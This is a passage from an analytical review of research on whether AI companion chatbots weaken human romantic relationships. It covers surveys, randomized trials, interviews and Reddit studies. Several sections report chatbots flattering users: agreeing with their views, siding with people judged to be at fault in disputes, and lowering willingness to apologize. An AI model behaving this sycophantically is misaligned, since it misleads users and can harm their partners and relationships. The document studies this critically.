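The failed replications make it unlikely that a brief look at attractive strangers does much to a relationship. A companion gives people more to compare than a picture does, because it also seems to listen, asks questions and responds to the user's own worries. In The Tyee's *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me* (2026), Denise Marigold, the relationship researcher who tried Replika, describes how her companion Nate asked when she felt she had truly become herself, then followed up on her answer, and she appreciated the interest. The article points out that people often feel awkward about starting deep conversations, so a chatbot may be better at this than a partner, who could do it but rarely does.

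Conversation can also create a bond, as it did in the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, whereas participants in the centerfold experiments never interacted with the people in the pictures. Companion users may also return every day for months, which gives them time to get used to a new standard for judging a partner.

AI companions also tend to be sycophantic, affirming what their users already think. A loving partner sometimes has to disagree, or has had a bad day and wants comfort too. If users come to see constant agreement as normal, an honest partner could not meet that standard.

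Users may not apply a chatbot's standard to a person. Owning a calculator doesn't make people dissatisfied with a spouse's arithmetic, and they may likewise think of patience as something chatbots are good at. The comparison also hurts the partner only if the companion does better at something the user cares about. Otherwise it favors the partner, and could even make the user appreciate the relationship more. The risk should be greatest when the partner already gives little attention, but in those couples it is hard to tell how much of the dissatisfaction comes from the companion.

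### The closest experiments so far

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how people rate their own partner after using an AI companion. The virtual bartender experiments, which came close, found that people desired their partner more after flirting with the bartender. But the bartender recited recorded lines for a few minutes, so it could not set a high standard for conversation.

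The best evidence that a chatbot can change how people feel about human company is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, each with a different version of GPT-4o. One version agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. The fourth group did not talk to an AI.

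By the end of the study, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with others and felt about as well understood by the people in their lives. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This narrower gap accounted statistically for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The pattern is consistent with a higher comparison level, since people felt about as well understood by others but were less satisfied with their interactions.

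If satisfaction with a partner fell by the same 0.20 standard deviations, the investment model would predict that commitment would fall by about 0.10, roughly as much as if alternatives improved by half a standard deviation. That would be a small change for any one couple, but the 0.20 drop appeared after only 12 conversations with a chatbot that had no character and kept no record between sessions. A romantic companion might have a larger effect.

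However, the question covered social life in general, and romantic partners may be less affected. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with an agreeable or neutral chatbot, then imagine discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to feel understood than those who used the neutral one (0.18 standard deviations). The effect was larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than a romantic partner. People may have a firmer idea of what to expect from a partner, or may value a partner for more than good advice.

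The three-week experiment mainly compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, so it shows the effect of agreement rather than the effect of using AI at all. Ibrahim and colleagues had also listed satisfaction with social life in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome, which makes that result more tentative. A direct test would assign people in relationships to an AI companion, a neutral chatbot or neither, and ask about their partner and their expectations before and after. It would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.20.

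## Time and confidences that go to the AI instead of other people

An AI companion could weaken a relationship even if the user never sees it as a rival to their partner, because it takes up time and hears things that the partner might otherwise have heard. In the investment model, commitment rises with what people have put into a relationship. Much of that builds up slowly, through evenings together, shared secrets and reconciliations after quarrels. If a user spends those evenings with a chatbot and confides in it instead, their investment in the partner stops growing, even if their satisfaction and alternatives stay the same.

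Researchers use "displacement" to mean time or closeness given to an AI that would otherwise have gone to people. It is hard to measure because it depends on what someone would have done without the AI. An hour with a chatbot takes no time from a spouse if it replaces an hour of television, so heavy use alone is not evidence of displacement.

### What a couple would lose

A chatbot can't undo what a couple has already shared, so confiding in one instead of a partner would mostly slow the growth of a relationship. A couple who have a long talk two evenings a week will have had about 1,000 of them after ten years. If one partner takes half of the talks to a chatbot during the eleventh year, the couple will end that year with about 5% fewer than they would have had. If this happens in their first year, they will end it with half as many. New relationships should therefore be affected most.

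Rusbult measured investments by asking people to judge how much they had put into a relationship, and a recent year of confiding little in a partner may weigh heavily in that judgment. If that year left someone's investments half a standard deviation smaller than they would have been, the average weights that Rusbult and colleagues list predict that commitment would be lower by 0.5 × 0.240, or 0.12 standard deviations. Improving the person's alternatives by half a standard deviation would lower predicted commitment by about the same amount.

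Unlike time, the same confidence can be given to both an AI and a partner. A woman who tells a chatbot that she is afraid of losing her job can still tell her husband at dinner, but she may not if she no longer feels the need. He then loses the chance to comfort her, which would have been an investment on his side. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that when users turn their attention to an AI companion, the people around them also lose support and shared experiences. Confiding in a chatbot instead of a partner could therefore lower the partner's commitment, even if the partner has never used one.

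### How a companion could help instead

The opposite hypothesis is that AI companions help users in their relationships with other people. A less lonely person may be easier to live with and may ask less of a tired partner. Users can also rehearse a hard conversation with the AI before having it with the person concerned. The woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, for example, learned from a chatbot to tell her boyfriend when she was upset. Her conversations with the AI took time, but her boyfriend knew more about her as a result.

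A week-long experiment in De Freitas's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) gives some support to the claim about loneliness. People felt less lonely after each chatbot session than before it, and those who sent more messages felt a larger drop. But loneliness also declined gradually in the control group, and 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. If the people who left were those the chatbot didn't help, the results would overstate its benefit. The researchers compared people with similar demographics to reduce this problem, but that cannot correct for how much someone liked the chatbot.

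Even if an AI companion does relieve loneliness, that relief could either help or harm human relationships. Loneliness is unpleasant, and the discomfort pushes people to call a friend or start a conversation with their spouse. A companion that eases the discomfort may also make people less likely to reach out.

### A year on Character.AI

The longest study of displacement among companion users is by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, 439 of whom responded again about 12 months later. They measured the intensity of people's chatbot use, their use of chatbots for companionship and their willingness to share personal matters with chatbots. Intensity covered time spent, the number of chatbots a person felt at ease confiding in and how far chatbot use had become part of their day. In the second survey, participants also reported how much time a day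 they had spent with other people in person over the past week.

People who engaged more with chatbots reported spending less time with others in person. The table's coefficients show how many standard deviations in-person time changes when engagement rises by one standard deviation. The first column includes 108 former chatbot users, whose engagement the researchers counted as zero.

| Engagement at the second survey | All 439 people | 331 who still used chatbots |
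|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Sharing personal matters | −0.15 | −0.11 |

These associations are modest. Participants chose from six ranges of time, from under 10 minutes to over three hours a day. If their answers about people varied as much as their answers about chatbots, a coefficient of −0.17 is about a quarter of a step between ranges. For someone in the middle of the scale, where a step is an hour, that is about 15 minutes a day. Being male was more strongly associated with in-person time (−0.22) than any measure of engagement was.

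The study also doesn't show whether engagement with the chatbot reduces in-person time or having less in-person time leads people to engage more. Zhang and colleagues measured both in the same survey and had not asked about in-person time a year earlier, so they don't know whether anyone's social life had shrunk. Someone who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and began chatting to fill the evenings would produce the same pattern as someone who saw friends less because of the chatbot. The statistical model adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the platform, but not for such changes.

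Zhang and colleagues also asked whether lower in-person time explains why heavier users report lower well-being. The indirect effect is the link between engagement and in-person time multiplied by the link between in-person time and well-being, for example −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02 standard deviations. The remaining direct associations were larger, at −0.05 to −0.06, so in-person time accounts for only about 30% of the total, although they attribute the lower well-being mainly to reduced contact with people in the paper's summary. The direct associations were not statistically significant, which makes them uncertain but doesn't show that they are zero.

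For couples, the main weakness is that the question about in-person time covered friends, family, classmates and coworkers together, so it may be a very poor measure of time with a partner. Single participants reported about as much in-person time as those in relationships, though one would normally expect people with partners to have more. Someone could have cut evenings with their spouse from three hours to one and still given the highest answer because they work in a busy office.

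About 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment platform by the second survey, and the most intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but displacement should be greatest among the heaviest users, and a correction can only estimate what the missing ones would have said.

The most useful result for the investment model may be that people who used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to use them more for companionship and share more personal matters a year later, even after adjusting for their earlier companionship use and sharing. This is consistent with people first spending time with a chatbot and then confiding in it. But a quarter of those who returned for the later survey had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many users do not build up a long history with one.

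### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

Randomized trials can separate the effect of using an AI companion from differences between people who choose one and people who don't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The games were a good comparison because they also involve typing alone at a screen. The 155 people who finished reported on their loneliness and social health, a broad measure of how they felt about their friendships, family and community. They also rated how much the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends.

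The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these. The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the gap had disappeared by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, which would count against displacement. However, the three questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now," and did not mention people. Participants who had become lonelier or were looking forward to their next chat with Replika could also have given higher answers.

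People who saw Replika as more humanlike gave it more credit for improving their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day, but they did not score better on social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the social health questions didn't measure, or they may have liked the chatbot and judged its effects generously.

The null results are weak evidence that companions are harmless. With about 77 people in each group, the trial had only about one chance in four of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Only one of the 18 questions on social health was about a spouse or partner, and Guingrich and Graziano did not report it separately. Participants had not chosen to have a companion, and few wanted to keep it, so the chatbot is unlikely to have displaced much contact with other people. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up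 had continued chatting, while 62% of the other group had continued with the word games.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used general chatbots socially for at least 10 minutes a day and 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. They also came to like spending time with other people more than they had before.

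Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people, over half of them married or in a relationship, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

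Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less with other people (a coefficient of −0.02 for each). Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season could explain both. Participants assigned personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, ended a little lonelier (0.03) but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06) than those who chose their own topics. The difference in loneliness, though small, goes against the idea that confiding in a chatbot relieves loneliness more than other ways of using it.

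In a randomized trial, the participants who used ChatGPT longest each day ended up lonelier and socializing less than lighter users, even after adjusting for their starting levels of both. This doesn't prove that chatbot use replaced time with other people, because the researchers randomized only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, and those having a bad month may have talked more.

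Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, whereas the average answer in Zhang and colleagues' first survey was close to the 31-to-60-minute option. An extra five minutes is too little to take an evening away from a partner. The trials therefore provide little evidence about displacement among heavy users, and researchers could not ethically assign people to fall in love with a chatbot for a year.

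### Where people take their problems

In the 2026 trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks with an agreeable chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, but it did affect whom they wanted to ask for personal advice. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek such advice from their assigned chatbot and from close friends and family. People still favored friends and family, but the gap between the ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeable chatbot than among users of a neutral one. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted statistically for more than half of this difference.

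In another of their experiments, people who had discussed a problem with the agreeable chatbot were more likely than users of the neutral one to feel that they had talked about it enough (0.26 standard deviations). Someone who feels this way could end up not confiding in their spouse, without ever deciding to withhold the problem. The effect was somewhat stronger when the usual confidant was a friend or relative (0.29) than when it was a romantic partner.

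Both experiments measured what people felt inclined to do, not whether they later talked to anyone. Talking to any chatbot may also reduce the need to tell a partner, and a comparison with a neutral chatbot would not detect that effect.

### Flattering advice after a quarrel

The effort of making up after a quarrel is also an investment. A partner who apologizes gives up some pride, and a couple who have come through several bad fights have something that a new couple lacks. People now often take such quarrels to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked AI for relationship advice.

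The researchers first tested 11 leading AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster about half the time.

They then ran three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict in a live chat. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial products do. Afterward, everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings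 were after flattering replies than after the alternative.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how humanlike the reply sounded | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The 10% drop in the live chat is the best guide to ordinary life, since participants had a stake in the conflict. It was about half a point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation. The conflicts were fairly minor and could involve anyone, not just a partner. Participants reported what they were willing to do, so the figures would not include an apology made a week later, after someone saw how upset their partner was.

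Neither a friendlier style nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a significant difference. A flattering friend might therefore do as much damage as a flattering chatbot. The chatbot is more worrying because it flatters more readily and is available when someone has just left the room angry.

Part of the explanation may be that flattering replies leave the other person out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the non-flattering one did. The chatbot also has only the user's account of the quarrel, so a partner's reasons may never come up.

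Ibrahim and colleagues got a different result in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, which tested whether an agreeable chatbot makes users think worse of the other person in a conflict. After one conversation, users of the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral chatbot did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

The two findings can both be right. In the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with replies that told participants they were wrong, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that took no side. So some of the gap in willingness to repair may come from criticism prompting people to apologize, as well as from flattery discouraging them. The experiments also measured different things, and someone can understand why their partner is hurt and still feel no need to apologize.

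### Chatbots as relationship coaches

A well-designed chatbot might work as a coach if its criticism can prompt an apology, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the live-chat experiment, people who used the less flattering chatbot were more willing to repair their conflict than those who used the flattering one. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the less flattering version may have helped, or it may only have done less harm. The rehearsal hypothesis also lacks this comparison. Testing it would require comparing people who practice a conversation with a chatbot to people who write down their thoughts or go straight to their partner, and then checking whether the conversation took place.

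A coach for couples also has to deal with two people. None of the trials above assigned couples to a chatbot or asked the other partner what had changed. Someone who feels calmer and better understood after a chat would count as a success in a survey of users, even if their partner found them more stubborn.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an AI could instead join a conversation between partners and help them talk or do things together. They have not tested this, but it would address two of the problems in the experiments on quarrels, because the chatbot would have both accounts of the dispute and the partners would still spend time with each other and confide in each other. Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel now do so alone. Relationship advice is also the subject on which chatbots flatter users most often, according to an analysis of real conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues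 cite.

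## Relationship quality among people who have a partner and an AI companion

The most direct evidence on how AI companions affect couples is the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, which asked 2,431 young Americans about both their AI use and their human relationship. Heavy users of romantic companions were less likely than others to be in a highly stable relationship or to communicate well with their partner, but slightly more likely to be highly satisfied. Everyone answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether the heavy use or the weaker relationship came first.

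### How the survey compared heavy users with others

The respondents were 25 years old on average, and the final sample missed some of its quotas. For example, 11.4% of respondents were Hispanic, against a target of 18%. An unrepresentative sample matters less for comparing users with non-users than for estimating how many people use companions, because the comparison can still be fair as long as the link between AI use and relationship quality is similar in every group.

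The researchers measured three aspects of relationships with scales from earlier research. Five questions asked how satisfied people were with parts of the relationship, such as physical intimacy and communication. Four measured how well the couple communicated, and three measured relationship stability, or how unlikely the couple was to break up. Stability questions usually ask how often someone has thought about separating, so a low score means the person has doubts, not that the couple has split up. People gave consistent answers within each scale (reliability was between 0.83 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

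Willoughby and colleagues counted people as heavy users if they "often" chatted with a romantic companion and also "often" roleplayed romantically or sexually with one. Heavy users made up 9% of the sample, or about 220 people. The comparison group consisted of people who used companions occasionally, infrequently or never, although the chart of results labels them "No AI Use."

It is unclear whether the comparison group includes people who often chatted or often roleplayed, but not both. About 15% of respondents often chatted and 13% often roleplayed, so if 9% did both, another 10% did just one. If the comparison group includes them, and companions do affect relationships, the difference between heavy users and people who never use a companion is probably larger than the published difference.

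For each scale, the researchers divided people into those with a high-quality relationship and those with an average or poor one. They do not give the cutoffs, but these must differ widely between scales, because more than 80% of the comparison group counted as communicating well and only 42% as highly stable. Someone outside the highly stable group may therefore have an ordinary relationship.

The statistical models adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, but not for whether people were married. Married respondents used companions more than dating respondents did, and married couples are usually more stable, so not adjusting for marriage may hide part of the difference in stability between users and non-users. The models also left out loneliness and depression, which could lead people both to use a companion and to think about leaving their partner.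 If so, the results would make companions look more harmful than they are.

### What "46% less likely" means

The table shows the predicted chance of a high-quality relationship in each group after these adjustments, with the change calculated in two ways.

| Outcome | Others | Heavy users | Change in probability | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 points | −47% |
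| High-quality communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 points | −40% |
| High satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 points | +36% |

The survey report describes heavy use as lowering the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46%, and the researchers' article for the Institute for Family Studies repeats the figure. Most readers would take this to mean that the chance fell by nearly half, from 42% to about 23%. In fact it was 28% among heavy users. The published figure describes a fall in the odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

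odds for others = 42.4 ÷ 57.6 = 0.736

odds for heavy users = 28.2 ÷ 71.8 = 0.393

0.393 ÷ 0.736 = 0.53

Out of every 100 heavy users, 28 had a highly stable relationship, compared with the 42 that the model predicts for similar people who used companions less. The probability was therefore 14 percentage points lower, or about a third. The odds were about 47% lower, which matches the published 46% apart from rounding.

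Researchers often report odds because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly. Odds and probabilities are nearly the same for rare events but can differ widely for common ones. The difference is most misleading for the communication outcome, where a 40% fall in the odds is only a 10% fall in the probability.

All three differences are imprecise because there were only about 220 heavy users. A rough calculation that ignores the quotas and adjustments gives 95% confidence intervals of about 8 to 21 points for stability, 2 to 15 for communication and 1 to 14 for satisfaction. Heavy users were quite clearly less likely to have a highly stable relationship, but their advantage in satisfaction could be close to zero.

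Heavy use is also too uncommon to explain more than a small part of young couples' instability. Even if companions caused the whole 14-point difference, eliminating heavy use would raise the share of this sample in highly stable relationships only from 41.1% to 42.4%. A 14-point difference would still matter a great deal to heavy users.

### Higher satisfaction alongside lower stability

Willoughby and colleagues suggest that heavy users have a "fragile satisfaction," which could explain why the same people were both more satisfied and less stable. In their account, a person who is upset with their partner turns to the chatbot, feels better and never deals with the problem. The relationship seems fine until the person begins to want a partner who understands them as well as the AI seems to.

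The survey's detailed results do not fit this account very well. When the researchers analyzed the five satisfaction questions separately, heavy users were more satisfied only with physical intimacy. If a chatbot were soothing people after quarrels, they should also have been more satisfied with other parts of the relationship, such as communication.

A simpler explanation is that people with a strong interest in sex may be more sexually active in every way, whether with a partner, alone or with a chatbot. Heavy users reported slightly more sex with their partner than other people did (an average of 1.97 against 1.76 on the survey's frequency scale), as well as more masturbation (3.36 against 2.46) and more pornography use (2.94 against 2.17). These figures also count against the idea that sexual roleplay with a companion usually replaces sex with a partner. The companion could have increased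 desire for the partner, as flirting with the virtual bartender did, but the survey does not show whether this or a general interest in sex explains the difference.

Some people tend to choose high answers whatever the question, which could also explain much of the pattern. They would report using companions often, having more sex and being more satisfied. If the stability questions asked how often they thought about separating, this tendency would also make their relationships look unstable. The researchers removed people who always chose the highest or lowest answer, but people with a milder tendency would have stayed in the sample. The tendency would explain the lower communication scores only if those questions asked about negative behavior, such as criticizing each other.

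The investment model can explain lower stability without lower satisfaction. In Rusbult's story about Sarah and John, an appealing rival reduced commitment but not satisfaction. If an AI companion raised people's expectations, they should have been less satisfied. The survey results therefore fit the idea that a companion acts as a better alternative more closely than the idea that it raises expectations. This support is weak, because a better alternative would not by itself make a couple communicate worse, and many other explanations also predict lower stability.

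### Perceived realism in Hakala's thesis

*The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction* (Hakala, 2026), a master's thesis at Brigham Young University by one of the survey's researchers, used the investment model to study 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were in relationships. The sample size and age range match the survey's, so the thesis almost certainly uses the same data, and a result that appears in both counts as one finding.

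Hakala also found that people who used romantic companions more were in less stable relationships, and that the strength of this link depended on how real the companion seemed to them. Use was unrelated to satisfaction overall, but the two were linked among people who found their companion highly realistic. The thesis's full title suggests that this link was positive, since it describes companions as sustaining satisfaction while "eroding" stability. Like the survey, the thesis cannot establish causation, so the word "eroding" is not justified.

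Realism probably matters. Students in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues felt less close to a partner they believed to be an AI. Someone who finds a companion lifelike should therefore get more of what they would otherwise want from a person, which makes the companion a better alternative. The investment model's account would gain support if the link with instability was strongest among these users.

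However, research on derogation suggests the opposite. Committed people find fault mainly with alternatives that seem threatening, and a lifelike companion is more likely to seem threatening than one the user regards as a game. Realism could therefore make a companion more attractive to some people and make others wary of it. Perceived realism may also result from heavy use, such as talking to a companion every day for a year.

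The positive link with satisfaction at high realism fits the idea that a companion can make a relationship easier to live with by filling a gap. It also fits the researchers' idea of fragile satisfaction. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would have to check whether the satisfied users were still with their partners a few years later.

### Why the two analyses differ on satisfaction

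The survey report found a small gain in satisfaction among heavy users, but the thesis found no overall link. This difference probably reflects their methods rather than a real contradiction. The report compared the 9% who used companions most with everyone else, while the thesis examined companion use more generally. If only the heaviest users are more satisfied, testing for a steady trend across all levels of use could easily miss it.

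The two analyses also handled satisfaction differently. Suppose the cutoff for high satisfaction were an average of 4 out of 5. Someone who rated physical intimacy at 3 and answered the other four questions with a 4 would average 3.8 and miss the cutoff. Raising the intimacy rating to 4 would make them count as highly satisfied, even if nothing else had improved. Because about half of the sample fell on each side of the real cutoff, many people may have been close enough for one answer to move them across it.

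Hakala used structural equation modeling, which usually treats the questions on a scale as imperfect measures of one underlying quality. The method focuses on what the answers have in common, so a difference limited to physical intimacy would have little effect on the result. The survey's estimate is also imprecise, so no analysis of this sample would reliably detect a true gain of one or two points.

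The link with lower stability is better supported than the link with higher satisfaction. The difference in stability was the larger of the two in the survey, and it appeared under both methods. The link with higher satisfaction depends on how the researchers grouped people and on one question about physical intimacy.

### What the results can say about the theory

To test the investment model's explanation, researchers would have to measure the steps between using a companion and thinking about leaving, including commitment and quality of alternatives. Willoughby and colleagues list relationship measures only for satisfaction, communication and stability. The thesis takes its framework from the investment model, but its outcomes are satisfaction and stability. Neither result shows that people who use companions are less committed because they see better alternatives.

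The researchers say the direction of cause is unclear, and Brian Willoughby, the lead researcher, repeated this to Deseret News (2026). Even so, a heading in the report's summary states that companions decrease the stability of relationships, though the researchers acknowledge in the text below it that the data cannot show this. Since both publishers exist partly to promote marriage, the measurements are a better guide than the headings, and it would be useful for an outside team to reanalyze the data.

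By the same figures, heavy users in highly stable relationships made up about 2.5% of the whole sample (9% × 28.2%), and all people in highly stable relationships made up 41.1%. About 6% of people in highly stable relationships were therefore heavy users (2.5 ÷ 41.1), compared with 11% of people in less stable ones. The survey would give the same results if companions had no effect on relationships and people with doubts about their relationship were nearly twice as likely to become heavy users.

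*The Arc of Artificial Romance* describes a 21-year-old student who began a relationship with a Character.AI companion while her boyfriend was considering breaking up with her. In a survey, she would have counted as a companion user in an unstable relationship, although the instability came first. The companion may still have made things worse. She described it as something she kept returning to, and by the time of the interview she was trying to break away from it.

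The Institute for Family Studies article notes that some respondents may also have started using a companion before they met their partner, but the published results do not separate them from those who started during the relationship. A companion may have kept these respondents from investing fully in the new relationship, rather than drawn them away from an existing partner.

Another bias could make companions look less harmful than they are. The survey included only people who were in a relationship at the time. Anyone whose relationship had ended because of a companion was missing unless they had found a new partner, so the survey left out the relationships that suffered most.

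Personality could also explain the results if it affects both AI use and commitment. For example, a companion that never needs comfort might appeal especially to people with an avoidant attachment style, who tend to be less committed to their partners. Their relationships would be less stable than other people's whether or not they used AI, and adjusting for age, sex and education would not correct for this.

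### Interviews with partnered users

Interviews can show how an outcome came about, but not how common it is. *The AI Amplifier Effect* draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited mainly on the Chinese social media platform Rednote. Ten also had a human partner. The interviews took place between November 2024 and May 2025 and produced more than 62 hours of recordings.

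The outcomes varied widely. One woman said her relationship with her real partner improved after the AI eased her stress. Eight participants, not all of them partnered, saw an AI relationship as a supplement to human romance. Others felt love should be exclusive. One said she would tell her companion and end their relationship if she met someone in real life.

Another woman said she had become more selfish and got upset whenever someone disagreed with her. Her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed the change. She had started talking to the AI because her therapist suggested it to ease her emotions, but the therapist later advised her not to rely on it too much. She could not accept this because she wanted the AI to be on her side. She still went to her partner with practical problems such as the mortgage, which she said an AI could not help with in the same way. She relied on her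 partner less for emotional support but still needed their help with money, as the idea of partial alternatives would predict.

The researchers explain these differences with what they call the AI amplifier effect. In their account, a companion adapts to the user, so it strengthens the user's existing state instead of correcting it. For example, it encourages someone recovering from a bad experience to keep recovering, but it also makes it easier for someone who avoids conflict to keep avoiding it.

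If this is right, the average effect on couples could be small even though the effect on particular couples is large. Suppose companions raised stability by 10 points in the half of couples already doing well and lowered it by 10 points in the other half. The average change would be zero, so a survey that reported only the average would miss both effects. A survey that happened to include more struggling couples would find an average decline.

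The amplification idea can explain almost any result after the fact. One participant turned to AI to cope with a violent former partner, and at first she made her companion resemble him. She gradually reshaped it into a guide, and reported becoming calmer at work and more confident. Her life was going badly when she began, so simple amplification would have made it worse. The researchers say that AI can strengthen qualities a person already has but has not been able to use. That may be true, but it means any good outcome can be attributed to a hidden strength and any bad one to a hidden problem. To test the idea, researchers would have to assess people before they start using a companion and predict who will benefit.

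These accounts also leave out people who had tried a relationship with an AI and given it up, because participants had to be in a continuing one. Most participants were young women. The interviewers belonged to the same online culture as the participants, and two of them had tried AI intimacy themselves. They say this made people more open with them but could also have led them to interpret the accounts favorably. Their likely bias is therefore opposite to that of the institutes behind the survey, but both kinds of study found a mixture of good and bad outcomes.

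*The Arc of Artificial Romance* adds a clearer example of emotional displacement within a couple. One woman now turned to her AI companion first for emotional support, and said that talking to it had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. "He's probably the biggest victim of that," she said, though she did not consider it a big problem. A survey of users alone may miss harm, since her boyfriend might have given a different answer.

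### Reddit posts about human partners

For *My Boyfriend is AI*, researchers used a language model to classify the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members. In 4.1% of the posts (about 62), the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI companion. In 0.7% (about 11), the writer was keeping it secret from the partner.

The study's percentages do not show how many users have partners or keep secrets from them, because the researchers counted posts rather than people. The study says 72.1% of users are single, but this overstates the finding, because that category combined posts by single people with posts that did not mention a partner. A married woman's post showing her AI boyfriend would have counted toward that figure if it did not mention her husband.

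Secret use is also probably less visible than open use in the Reddit posts. Users write under pseudonyms, but someone hiding a companion from a spouse may still not want to discuss it in a public forum. Regular users in the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, who could answer privately, reported much more concealment than the posts showed. The collection also contained only the most popular posts, from a community that welcomes positive stories about AI relationships.

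About 9% of the posts discussed how an AI companion had affected the writer's human relationships, including those with family and friends. The effects were neutral or mixed in 4.0% of all posts (about 60), positive in 3.1% (about 47) and negative in 2.0% (about 30). The ratio of positive to negative effects means little because of how the researchers chose the posts. The negative posts are more informative because their writers described harm despite having a reason to present AI relationships favorably.

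The classification is also uncertain. When the researchers had a different language model sort the same posts, its answers correlated only moderately with the first model's (about 0.5 for questions with a single answer). A few mistakes could double or halve a count as small as 11, though they would make little difference to a count of 1,000.

Some of the posts describe partners who knew about the AI companion, and their reactions differed. One woman wrote that her husband was not jealous and welcomed her AI relationship because he could see it changing her when years of therapy had not. Another woman's boyfriend told her that he was no longer comfortable with her companion, Cipher. She loved him and they rarely had problems, but she wrote that she was "on the fence between my BF and Cipher." In the terms of the investment model, the companion had become an alternative to her boyfriend, and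 unhappiness alone does not seem to explain why she hesitated.

Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, studied 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 whose writers said they had a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. Over that period, discussion in these communities moved away from the pleasures of intimacy and toward company rules, technical problems and real-life consequences. Posts about real-life harm could therefore become more common even if the harm happens no more often.

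### A study that could separate cause from effect

To find out whether AI companions weaken relationships, researchers would need to survey people before they start using one. They could recruit couples and ask both partners every month for a year or two about their satisfaction, their commitment, their investments in the relationship and their alternatives to it. The questions about alternatives would have to mention life with an AI companion, because people might otherwise think only of other partners. If 5% of participants became heavy users within a year, a panel of 4,000 people would include about 200 new heavy users. Researchers could then compare each new user's answers with that person's earlier answers and with those of similar people who did not start using a companion.

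The order of the changes would help to separate the possible explanations.

| Explanation | Before AI use begins | After AI use begins |
|---|---|---|
| The companion is a better alternative | Commitment is steady | Alternatives improve, then commitment falls |
| The companion raises expectations | Commitment is steady | Satisfaction falls, then commitment falls |
| The companion displaces the partner | Commitment is steady | Investments stop growing, then commitment falls |
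| Unhappy people seek out companions | Commitment is already falling | It falls no faster than before |

Questioning both partners would also address the problem of people who give high answers to every question, because one person's answering habits do not affect their partner's answers. If a user reported more thoughts of leaving but their partner noticed no change in the relationship, researchers would have reason to doubt that the companion had done much damage.

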